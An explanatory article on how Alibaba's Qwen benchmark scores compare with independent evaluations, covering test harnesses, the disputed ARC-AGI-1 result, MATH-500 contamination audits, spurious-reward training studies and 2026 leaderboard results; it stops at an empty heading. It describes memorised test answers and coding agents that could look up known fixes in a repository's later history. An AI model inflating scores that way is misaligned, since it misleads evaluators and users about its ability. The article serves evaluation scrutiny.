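# Alibaba's Qwen models: benchmark claims and independent evaluations

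## How Alibaba reports Qwen's scores and how outsiders check them

Qwen is a family of large language models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which opened the first version to the public in 2023. Alibaba publishes many of the models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and test them. It offers others only through its own apps and cloud service. Each release comes with benchmark results that compare the new model with its rivals in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. These scores are self-reported, meaning that Alibaba ran the tests itself. An independent score comes from someone who did not build the model.

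Alibaba released the open-weight series Qwen2.5 on 19 September 2024 and Qwen3 on 29 April 2025, according to Qwen's release log. Among its flagship models, which carry the name "Max", Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) had closed weights. Qwen3.8-Max reached Alibaba's cloud on 3 August 2026, and Alibaba released its weights nine days later, though the downloadable version lacks image input and cannot switch off its reasoning mode. Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November 2026 with closed weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights*, contrasted this with "earlier Qwen flagships", but of the three named here, only Qwen3.8-Max had open weights.

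### How a score comes about

A benchmark score looks like a property of a model, but it also depends on the test setup, or harness: the prompts, tools, limits and grading that the tester chose. A model that Alibaba released on 21 July 2025, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, makes a good example, because its documentation spells out several of these choices. (The name means 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active at a time, trained to follow instructions, version of July 2025. It answers directly, without a separate block of reasoning first.)

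A tester first chooses which questions to use. Many benchmarks have several versions, and scores on different versions are not directly comparable. Qwen's model card, the page that accompanies the download, gives the version and date range for the coding test LiveCodeBench, but it gives only the names of some other tests.

The score also depends on the prompt. For maths problems, the model card recommends telling the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. For multiple-choice questions, it recommends asking for the chosen letter in a named field in JSON, a fixed data format. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the grading program cannot read its answer. The tester also decides whether the model may use tools, such as a program that runs code. On a problem that needs long arithmetic, the model may get the right answer only if it has such a tool.

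A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and how the tester counts them. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. If a model has probability p of solving a question on each independent try, and the tester counts the question as solved when any of k tries succeeds, the expected score is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 30%, the expected score is 51% with two tries and 76% with four. Averaging the four tries instead would still give about 30%, with less noise than a single try.

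The token budget limits how much text the model may write (a token is a word or a piece of one). A model that reaches the limit before it finishes working gives no answer. For the July 2025 Instruct model, Alibaba recommends a limit of 16,384 tokens for most queries. For the Thinking version, which reasons at length before answering, Qwen set the limit at 81,920 tokens on the hardest tasks and 32,768 on the rest. The two versions differ less than their names suggest. *a quiet day* (2025), from AI News, a newsletter that summarises online discussion, noted that the Instruct model used over three times as many tokens as its predecessor did without reasoning. Some of its improvement over the predecessor may therefore come from longer answers, and that part is worth less to users who won't pay for the extra text.

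Scores also depend on how answers are graded. A program can check a number but not an essay, so testers often have another model judge the responses to open-ended requests. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the judge for Alibaba's 79.2 on Arena-Hard v2, a test of this kind, and another judge could well have given a different score. Alibaba also made choices about which versions of rival models to compare. A footnote in the model card discloses that the tool-use rows show results for an older version of OpenAI's GPT-4o than the one named at the head of the column, because Alibaba had no access to the newer version's tool-calling interface.

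None of this requires bad faith, and the effects can be very large. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a public set of puzzle games under the benchmark's official setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, the same model scored 38.3% on the same games. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but François Chollet, co-founder of the organisation that runs the benchmark, largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out setups that are built for one benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can switch on. This rule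 would also work for judging Alibaba's setups.

### Contamination, overfitting and held-out tests

Even a fair setup can produce a misleading score if the model's training data contains test questions or answers, which is called contamination. Benchmark overfitting is training or tuning that raises scores on a known test more than it raises ability on similar new tasks. Contamination is the most direct cause of overfitting, but either can occur without the other. For example, a developer might write 100,000 practice problems in the exact style of a coding benchmark without copying any of its questions. The training data would be uncontaminated, but the score could still overstate the model's general coding ability. Conversely, a model may have been trained once on a web page containing an exam answer, among trillions of other words, and retained nothing from it.

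A held-out test keeps its questions private so that nobody can train a model on them. ARC Prize, Chollet's organisation, does this with a hidden set of games for ARC-AGI-3. Privacy prevents contamination as long as the questions do not leak, but it only partly prevents overfitting, because a developer can still train a model heavily on public examples of the same type. If a model does much better on public questions than on equally difficult hidden ones under the same setup, contamination or overfitting is likely.

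Outsiders can seldom inspect Qwen's training data to see whether it included test questions. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, from a university centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gave Alibaba no credit for naming its public datasets or describing how it crawls the web. According to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, which the Stanford graders quote, the team removed example answers that looked too similar to possible validation items (questions set aside for testing) at an early stage of the reasoning training. This safeguard covered a small, selected set of examples, not the 36 trillion tokens of text on which Alibaba first trained the models. When a model's weights are open, outsiders can test what it has memorised without seeing its training data, as researchers did with Qwen2.5 and the maths test MATH-500.

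### Two kinds of summary number

Because few readers want twenty separate scores, evaluators combine them into a composite index. One example is the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which is a weighted average of benchmark scores. The choice of weights can decide which model ranks higher. On Alibaba's card, the July 2025 model scores 70.3 on AIME25, a high-school mathematics competition, and 57.3 on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, without its reasoning mode, scores 33.9 and 70.7. With equal weights, Qwen leads by 63.8 to 52.3. If the maths test counts for one fifth and the coding test for four fifths, Claude leads by 63.3 to 59.9. Both weightings are valid, but they suit different users. An index that changes its contents between versions can also reorder models that have not changed.

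An Arena rating has a different origin. Arena is a website, earlier known as Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that launched the site, borrowed the rating system of chess, in which a logistic curve with base 10 converts a difference in ratings into a chance of winning. LMArena later described its method as a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of ratings that best predicts all the votes together. It multiplies the resulting coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, purely so that the numbers look like chess ratings. The 1,000 drops out of any comparison between two models. For a lead of d points, the expected win rate is

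1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A model can rank several places above another on LMArena's leaderboard and still lose nearly half of their direct contests. The site's visitors write their own requests, which makes it hard for developers to train on the exact questions in advance. But visitors vote for the answer they like, and they may like a long, well-formatted answer that is wrong. LMArena publishes its ranking code, which includes an adjustment for style and a margin of error for each rating.

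### The disputed ARC-AGI-1 score

The best-known dispute over a single Qwen score also involved the July 2025 model, and concerned its result on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles designed by Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the puzzles rely on basic knowledge that children typically acquire before the age of four. A language model receives the grids as text and has to write its answer grid as text, so the format of the answer matters more than on most tests.

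Alibaba's card lists the new model at 41.8% in a row labelled only "ARC-AGI". The previous version had 4.3%, Claude Opus 4 had 30.3%, and no other model in the table passed 14%. The card does not give the set of puzzles, the prompt or the number of attempts. Those details matter because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the organisation itself runs and verifies tests on a "semi-private" set of puzzles that it does not publish, while anyone can run the public puzzles and report the result.

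According to AI News, Chollet wrote within two days of the release that ARC Prize could not reproduce the score on either the public or the semi-private puzzles. In its tests, the model performed in line with other recent models of the same type. Chollet advised people to rely only on scores that ARC Prize had verified. A member of the Qwen team replied that the team had used JSON to read the model's answers and offered to share a reproduction privately. Alibaba's score is nearly four times the 11% listed in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct (Jul 2025)*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results. A commenter in that week's Hacker News thread *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507* attributed the same 11% to ARC Prize's own test.

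Commenters in the thread suggested that Alibaba had used the public puzzles, which are somewhat easier and may have leaked into the training data. Chollet's statement that ARC Prize had also tried the public puzzles counts against this. A model that had memorised them should have done well in ARC Prize's test too, unless its recall depended on a particular prompt. The likelier causes are differences between the two runs, such as the answer format, number of attempts or token limit, or a mistake on one side.

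The Qwen team's explanation is possible, but the answer format would need to have had a large effect. If it accounts for the whole gap between 41.8% and 11%, then either ARC Prize's grading rejected about three of every four correct answers, or asking for JSON made the model much better at solving the puzzles, which would be surprising. Anyone with both sets of raw answers could check which happened by running each set through the other side's grader. Another commenter in the tosh thread linked to evaluation code that the Qwen team had put online, but nobody there reported running it.

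A failed reproduction like this shows that the 41.8% score depends on more than the model itself, so it isn't comparable with ARC Prize's verified scores for other models. It does not show that Alibaba invented the number or trained on the puzzles. Even a successful rerun of Alibaba's code would not have fully supported the table's claim that Qwen beats Claude Opus 4 by more than eleven points, because that comparison is fair only if both models were tested with the same prompts, number of attempts and answer format.

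The gap also does not extend to the rest of the card. On Aider-Polyglot, Epoch AI lists the same model at 60%, slightly above the 57.3% that Alibaba claimed. Qwen models have since scored far above the disputed figure. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Qwen3.8-27B, an August 2026 model with about a ninth as many parameters, at 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The best models on that list reach 98.5%.

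## Whether Qwen models had seen the answers to maths and coding tests

ARC Prize could not reproduce Alibaba's ARC-AGI-1 score, but outsiders easily get high scores from Qwen models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems from a dataset published in 2021. An odd result from June 2025 raised doubts about whether those MATH-500 scores measure mathematical ability.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several answers to each practice problem, a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and an update makes the rewarded answers more likely. Correct rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.1 percentage points from 49.4%. Random rewards still raised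 it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 gained little or nothing from random or wrong-label rewards, and some got worse.

Because a coin flip carries no information about mathematics, the extra correct answers must have come from something already in the model, either ability that the default setup failed to bring out or memory of the test.

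### The audit of MATH-500

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested directly whether the model had memorised the problems. They gave it the first part of each problem and had it continue the text, always choosing its most likely next token. Most partial problems could continue in many ways, so a model that reproduces the missing words exactly has very probably seen the problem before.

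One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because n must divide 24, and 24 has seven divisors above 1. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, the maths model's general-purpose counterpart, only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", which give no hint of powers or 2^24. The model completed the question word for word, reasoned through it and answered 7. Llama3.1-8B generated a different question, about divisors, and answered 16.

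The table gives the share of problems for which each model saw the first 60% of the text and reproduced the rest exactly. AMC, like AIME, is an American high-school competition. The two models without "Math" in their names are general-purpose.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 43.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
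| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The difference between the two AIME years is the hardest result to explain without contamination. The exams have the same style, so a model that was only good at guessing how competition problems continue should have completed a few from 2025 too. Minerva Math dates from 2022, yet Qwen completed almost none of its problems exactly, so models do not always memorise old public tests.

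Wu and colleagues also counted how often the continuation contained the correct answer. With 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% right and Llama3.1-8B got 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, Qwen got 2.0%. These figures are weaker evidence than the completion rates. Llama3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of MATH-500 in this setup even with the full questions, so its score had almost no room to fall. The instruction-tuned Llama is a fairer comparison. It went from 43.6% on full questions to 15.0% on partial ones, while Qwen went from 72.2% to 53.6%. LiveMathBench is also very hard, and Qwen solved only 7% of it even with the full questions.

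A model that has memorised a question but not its answer could still reconstruct the question from part of it and then work out the answer. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved its exact reconstructions at its usual rate of 72.2%, it would get about 39% of MATH-500 right from partial questions, but it got 53.6%. Remembered answers could account for the excess, but so could near-exact reconstructions that the strict count left out, or a tendency to remember the easier problems.

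AIME 2024 gives better evidence about whether Qwen models had seen answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of the thirty problems when given the full text, and also four when given only the first 40%, from which it reconstructed just five problems exactly. Since it solves about 13% of AIME problems, it should get fewer than one of those five right, and lucky guesses are rare because AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999. On AIME 2025, it solved five problems with the full text and none with 60% of it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the training data included solutions as well as questions.

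### The test with new arithmetic problems

Wu and colleagues argued that memory also explained the random-reward result. If so, random rewards should stop working on problems that the model could not have seen. To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping another 300 of each for validation.

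Training with correct rewards steadily improved the model, which eventually did better than the best of sixteen attempts by the untrained version. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, while rewards that favoured wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination, not mathematical strength, explained the gains from random rewards on MATH-500.

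The experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than Wu and colleagues suggest, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than being new. They are long calculations with many decimal places, while MATH-500's competition problems mostly require insight. The reward also differed, because exact answers were so rare that Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close ones, based half on absolute error and half on relative error. Random rewards may have failed because the model was bad at this kind of task, whether or not it had seen the problems.

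### What random rewards bring out

Both teams trace the random-reward effect to the same feature of the training algorithm, GRPO, which discourages an update from changing a token's probability by more than about 20% in either direction. Under random rewards, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average inside that band, but outside it a small net push remains, back towards the band. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a band from 0.4 to 0.6, so its probability can rise above the band or fall below it. A token at 0.85 has a band from 0.68 to 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, this token's probability can only fall below the band, and any net push is upwards. Over many updates, the model becomes even more likely to write what it was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues switched this limit off, the steady gains disappeared and results varied by chance from run to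 run.

The teams disagree about what the algorithm strengthens. Wu and colleagues argue that it strengthens the recall of stored answers. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code, which it did in 65% of its MATH-500 answers although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, against 28.0% of the answers without code. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6% of its answers. When they instead made every answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python, the score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

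That is strong evidence that the habit matters, but it does not rule out memory, since the training data could also have included worked solutions with code. Shao and colleagues suspect that it included many. When they changed the numbers in familiar problems, the model's accuracy held up, which counts against pure recall of answers. When they retold the problems as different stories, it stopped writing code. The explanation works differently for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which does worse with code and gained from the same sort of training mostly by writing less of it. In the February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues present code as one case of a broader effect in which training amplifies whatever behaviour was already common.

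A third explanation, which accounts for much of the gain, is that the prompt template lowered the model's starting score. Chat models normally receive each question inside a template, a fixed frame of text that marks who is speaking. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, trained to continue text rather than hold a conversation, and it does much worse with the template. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official template and 72.2% without it. Shao and colleagues' training raised the score by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%, slightly below the untrained model's score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argued in an online critique that a trained model should at least beat the same model with a better prompt, which requires no further training. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reported that even a prompt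 unrelated to the question improved the MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default.

The remaining alternative explanation is that Qwen is really good at maths. In *Mirage or Method?*, Haoze Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at the "Operation" puzzles in KOR-Bench, a reasoning test designed to depend little on prior knowledge, because Qwen was capable of solving them but showed no sign of contamination. Given part of a puzzle's text, Qwen2.5-7B never completed the rest exactly, yet random rewards raised its score from 27.2% to 53.6%. On other puzzles, which the model could hardly solve, random rewards had no effect or lowered its score.

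So random rewards can raise scores without contamination, which makes the June 2025 result poor evidence of contamination. There is still separate evidence that MATH-500 was contaminated. *Mirage or Method?* repeated the completion test on Qwen2.5-7B and got the same 21.2% on MATH-500 from 60% of the text. A chat template, a coding habit or skill at algebra can explain why a score rises after training with random rewards, but not how a model could predict that the missing part of a question mentions 2^24.

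### The same pattern in Qwen3

Qwen3, Alibaba's next generation of models, still had the problem. In the appendix to their audit, Wu and colleagues ran the completion test on three Qwen3 base models. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the 4-billion-parameter model reproduced the rest exactly for 21.8% of problems, the 8-billion model for 32.0% and the 14-billion model for 43.6%. Larger models generally memorise more of their training data, so contamination would produce this trend.

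The versions that Alibaba had trained further for conversation completed far fewer, between 5.2% and 7.4%. They may still have retained the problems, because such training teaches a model to reply to text instead of continuing it. The 14-billion-parameter version gave the correct answer to 24.8% of the problems when given only part of the text.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, January 2026) treats contamination in Qwen as established, even though two of its authors work at Alibaba. They found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but weaker, and no sign of it in Llama or OLMo. They also located a group of layers in the maths model that seem to trigger the recall of stored answers.

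To see how much of the improvement depended on this recall, they took 128 MATH-500 problems that the model got wrong before training with false rewards and right afterwards. They then partly suppressed the suspected mechanism wherever a detector flagged a problem as probably memorised. The detector flagged 79 of the 128 problems, but none in AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. That selectivity is impressive, but with the suppression the model got only 19 of the 128 problems wrong again. Either the suppression was too mild, or most of the gains had another source, such as the template.

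Part of Yan and colleagues' method also assumes what they set out to show. They label a problem as leaked if the model's answer went from wrong to right, and they treat Minerva Math as contaminated because its scores moved a lot. The earlier audit, however, found almost no exact completions on Minerva Math. The completion test is better evidence here because it does not depend on how a model responds to strange training.

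### Accident or intent, and Alibaba's filters

A model can memorise a test without anyone at the company intending it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, lists three routes: web pages that quote test questions, artificial practice data built from test problems, and public datasets that include the test portion. The developers searched their sources for 208 benchmarks and found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any one source. Even that small share would be 260,000 documents in a collection of a billion.

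Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) says the team removed training text that shared runs of consecutive tokens (words or symbols) with test questions. Because common formulas and code snippets also produce such matches, the team made the filter more lenient by removing text only if it also met a second condition, based on the longest sequence it shared with a test question. As a check, the team rescored its models without the test questions that shared a run of 13 tokens with the training data, and the results stayed about the same. This is reassuring about Qwen2 but is little evidence about Qwen2.5-Math, which came later and learned from different data.

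The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) describes a stricter rule for the coding models. The team removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words with the tests, which included MATH, the source of MATH-500. If Alibaba applied the same rule to the maths models, the rule should have caught plain copies of the questions. The completion rates suggest that Alibaba did not apply it, or that some copies differed enough to avoid a word match, for instance because formulas were typed differently. For Qwen3, the known removal of look-alike questions covered only a small set of reasoning examples. Stanford CRFM quotes Alibaba as saying that it raised the share of science, coding, reasoning and synthetic data, the riskiest material, in the second stage of the main training.

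Matching text in the training data does not always raise a score. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that much of MATH overlapped with its training data under a loose definition of overlap, but it estimated no resulting gain in performance. This fits Llama's low completion rates. A model may be able to recite a problem only after seeing it many times or in carefully selected maths data.

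None of this is evidence that Alibaba included the test questions deliberately. It trained its maths models on a large amount of mathematics from the web, where competition problems are widely copied, so carelessness alone could have produced the results. Proving intent would require the training data or records of a decision to leave the questions in.

### Leaks in coding tests

There is much less evidence on coding. Alibaba says it filtered HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises, from the data for Qwen2.5-Coder. The audits described above used maths and logic problems, so they neither confirm nor contradict this claim.

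Newer coding tests can also leak answers while the model is taking them. Many have the model work as an agent that can open files and run commands, and ask it to fix a known bug in a copy of a real software project. If the copy includes the project's later history, the agent can look up the fix that human programmers eventually made. Its score then overstates its ability, even if its training data contained none of the answers.

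The two kinds of leak need different checks. An answer learned in training is stored in the model's weights and affects every later run, but a completion test can expose it. An answer left in the test environment isn't stored in the weights, so evaluators have to read the record of the agent's commands to find it. They can then delete the later history and run the test again. A rerun doesn't fix the problem of a memorised solution, for which the only good remedy is new questions.

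### Scores on newer questions

The two AIME exams allow a rough estimate of how much contamination inflated Qwen's scores. Wu and colleagues ran each model sixteen times on the full questions, without a template, and averaged the results.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 12.3% | 10.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4% | 0.4% |

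The base model's score fell by more than half on the newer exam, but Llama lost nearly all of its score. The 2025 exam was probably harder for models of this size, in which case contamination would explain only part of Qwen's drop. The Instruct version, which Alibaba tuned to answer questions, lost only about two points. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

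These scores cannot be compared with the 70.3% on AIME 2025 that Alibaba reported for its much larger model of July 2025, because Wu and colleagues tested small models and cut every answer off at 4,096 tokens, a quarter of the length that Alibaba recommends for the July model. AIME 2025 was a better choice for Alibaba's model card than MATH-500 would have been, but its questions had been public since February 2025, five months before the model came out. The Qwen3 base models released in April 2025 could not complete any of the AIME 2025 questions from 60% of the text, but this does not show that models Alibaba trained later would also fail.

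## Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max: launch claims against Artificial Analysis and Arena

Artificial Analysis removed MATH-500, which Qwen models had partly memorised, from its Intelligence Index in August 2025. It removed AIME 2025 in January 2026, according to the version history that records both changes. The firm now relies mostly on long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and it keeps many of them private. Alibaba's 2026 flagships therefore face tests that are much harder to memorise.

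### Alibaba's coding claims for Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 with a post titled *Qwen4-Max: Your New Teammate Has Arrived*. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), Alibaba said that the model scored near the top of coding benchmarks and that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

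Fable 5.1 was no longer the leading model. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had announced version 5 of the Index, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol third at 55. Opus 5.5 also led FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of 132 coding tasks in real open-source projects, with 46%. Three other US models, not including Fable 5.1, tied for second at 42%. Qwen4-Max could therefore beat Fable 5.1 at coding and still trail several US models.

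The comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro depends heavily on the test. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents complete tasks through a command line, Kimi had the highest score of any model, 67%. On FrontierCode, the best open-weight model was a DeepSeek model with 28%, so Kimi, which Artificial Analysis counts as open-weight, can't have scored higher than that. A claim to beat Kimi "in coding" would therefore be much more impressive if it were based on Terminal-Bench than on FrontierCode.

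Outside testers had results for Qwen4-Max within days:

| Test | Qwen4-Max | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5.0.1 | 43 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58; Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | reportedly below Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 67% |
| Arena, web development | 1,750 (sixth) | Qwen3.8-Max: 1,676; Fable 5.1: just below 1,750 |
| Agent Arena | fourteenth | |
| SuperCLUE (Chinese) | 61.61 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 61.46; Tencent's Hy4: 61.01 |

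TecStudio published the Index score of 43 on launch day in *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro em índice* (2026). The 58 for Opus 5.5 comes from v5.0, but this makes little difference because in v5.0.1 Artificial Analysis only regraded a physics test that counts for 10% of the total. A five-point change on that test would move the Index by half a point.

The 15-point gap to the leader is large, but it doesn't contradict Alibaba's claim, because coding makes up only a quarter of the Index. The Terminal-Bench result counts against the claim to beat Kimi, at least on that test. The web-development ranking supports the claim to beat Fable 5.1, though the margin is very small.

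The gap also depends on each model's effort setting. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its maximum setting, which costs $10.04 per task, but only 35 at its lowest, which costs $0.98. Artificial Analysis had tested Qwen4-Max at a single setting, according to a user comment in *Qwen4 Max Review (2026)* from GYIBB, a site that summarises online opinion. A buyer with a fixed budget would need scores at several settings to choose between the two models.

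Alibaba's best result came from SuperCLUE, a test of general ability in Chinese. 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) reported that Qwen4-Max tied for first among Chinese models, since SuperCLUE treats any difference under one point as a tie. This ranking doesn't show how Qwen4-Max compares with US models. It may differ from the Intelligence Index partly because Artificial Analysis tests mainly in English.

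SuperCLUE also found a big improvement over Alibaba's previous flagship on coding tasks for agents, where Qwen4-Max scored 57.69 and the September version of Qwen3.8-Max scored 42.31. The older model ran out of time on 69.23% of the tasks, while the new one finished them all. These percentages are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the test had only 26 tasks and that Qwen4-Max solved four more of them. Part of the gain probably came from speed, although SuperCLUE must have given some credit for unfinished work, because the older model's score and timeout rate add up to more than 100%.

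### Why Qwen3.8-Max was slow and expensive

Alibaba made a more modest claim for Qwen3.8-Max in August, saying that it narrowly beat Kimi K3 on key benchmarks, according to Fortune's *Alibaba says its latest Qwen AI model beats Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that the model scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Index, ten points above Qwen3.7-Max but one below Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was also 25% cheaper to run.

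Alibaba's claim did hold on GDPval-AA, a set of 220 work tasks in which the model produces finished files. A panel of language models compares the results in pairs, and Artificial Analysis turns the judgements into ratings like those used in chess, with human experts at 1,000. Qwen3.8-Max reached 1,739, ahead of Kimi K3 at 1,685 and behind only Claude Opus 5 at 1,852. If these ratings follow the same curve as Arena's, the judges would prefer Qwen3.8-Max to Kimi K3 about 58% of the time, and Opus 5 to Qwen3.8-Max about 66% of the time.

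Qwen3.8-Max scored 468 points higher than Qwen3.7-Max on this test, largely because it worked longer, taking 64 steps per task compared with 14. Artificial Analysis had allowed longer runs since June, when it raised the limit to 250 steps.

The extra steps are expensive because the test resends the whole conversation to the model at each step. If every step adds the same amount of text, the model reads one unit at the first step, two at the second and so on. Fourteen steps then require 105 units of reading and 64 steps require 2,080, about 20 times as much. The Decoder reported an actual increase of 15 times. Checking one's work is a skill, and customers may well want a model that does more of it, but a score that omits the cost makes the new model look like better value than it is.

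The cost of running the September version supports this. In Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*, the model scores 34 on Index v5.0.2, against a median of 44 for comparable models, and takes 43.3 minutes per task, against a median of 11.7. Alibaba's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens are not high, but the model processed 14.6 billion input tokens and generated 151 million output tokens over the whole Index. The output cost about $900. The input would have cost about $29,000 at full price, or $3,500 if all of it had qualified for Alibaba's 88% discount on repeated text.

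The average cost was $10.03 per task. When Artificial Analysis launched v5, it paid almost exactly the same for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, which scored 58.

### Why the same model scored 56.6 and then 29

Artificial Analysis changed the Index several times between August and November, so Qwen3.8-Max's 22-point drop over that period does not reflect a loss of ability. The effect is even clearer for Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba released in May.

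| Period (2026) | Index version | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 4.0 | 56.6 | |
| Early August | 4.1 | 46 | 56 |
| Later in August | probably 4.1.1 | about 47 | 58 |
| September–October | 4.3 | 29 | 40 (open weights) |
| November | 5.0.2 | | 34 (September version) |

The figure of 29 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.7 Max*, whose list of tests matches v4.3. Comparing Qwen3.7-Max's 56.6 with Qwen4-Max's 43 would wrongly suggest that Alibaba's models got much worse in six months. In a SuperCLUE round that tested both generations, Qwen4-Max beat even Qwen3.8-Max by 18 points.

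*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Qwen3.8-Max a score of 58 instead of 56, and a lead of 11 points over its predecessor instead of ten. The scores probably differ because of an August update in which Artificial Analysis adopted a newer edition of one test and changed the models that grade three others. One of the graders it retired was Alibaba's own Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, the model in the ARC-AGI-1 dispute, which had checked answers on a test of long documents.

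Score gaps between models on the same version have been much steadier than the scores. Qwen3.8-Max led Qwen3.7-Max by 10 points on v4.1 and by 11 both after the August update and on v4.3. The v4.3 comparison uses the downloadable Qwen3.8-Max, which cannot read images. On a test of long PDF documents, Artificial Analysis gives page images to models that accept them and only text to the rest, so the hosted version might have scored higher.

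### What left the Index and what came in

Qwen3.8-Max did best on GDPval-AA and τ³-Banking, which simulates customer-service conversations at a bank. The two tests made up 34% of the Index in v4.1. Artificial Analysis cut their combined weight to 15% in v4.2, then to 10% in v4.3, when it removed τ³-Banking. It removed GDPval-AA in v5.0.

AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA replaced them. AA-Briefcase is a set of business projects that run over several simulated weeks, and AutomationBench-AA has agents carry out office routines across simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Salesforce. Version 5.0 added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks. The share of the Index with private questions or answers rose from 40% in v4.2 to 45% in v4.3 and 60% in v5.0.

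The loss of Qwen3.8-Max's best tests explains little of its drop between v4.1 and v4.3. It fell by 16 points and Qwen3.7-Max fell by 17, although Qwen3.7-Max had scored 468 points lower on GDPval-AA and should have been hurt much less by losing such tests. Kimi K3 fell by 13, from 57 to 44. The newer tests were harder for all three models. GDPval-AA still counted for 10% in v4.3, so its final removal may have hurt Qwen3.8-Max more.

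### The complaint about timing

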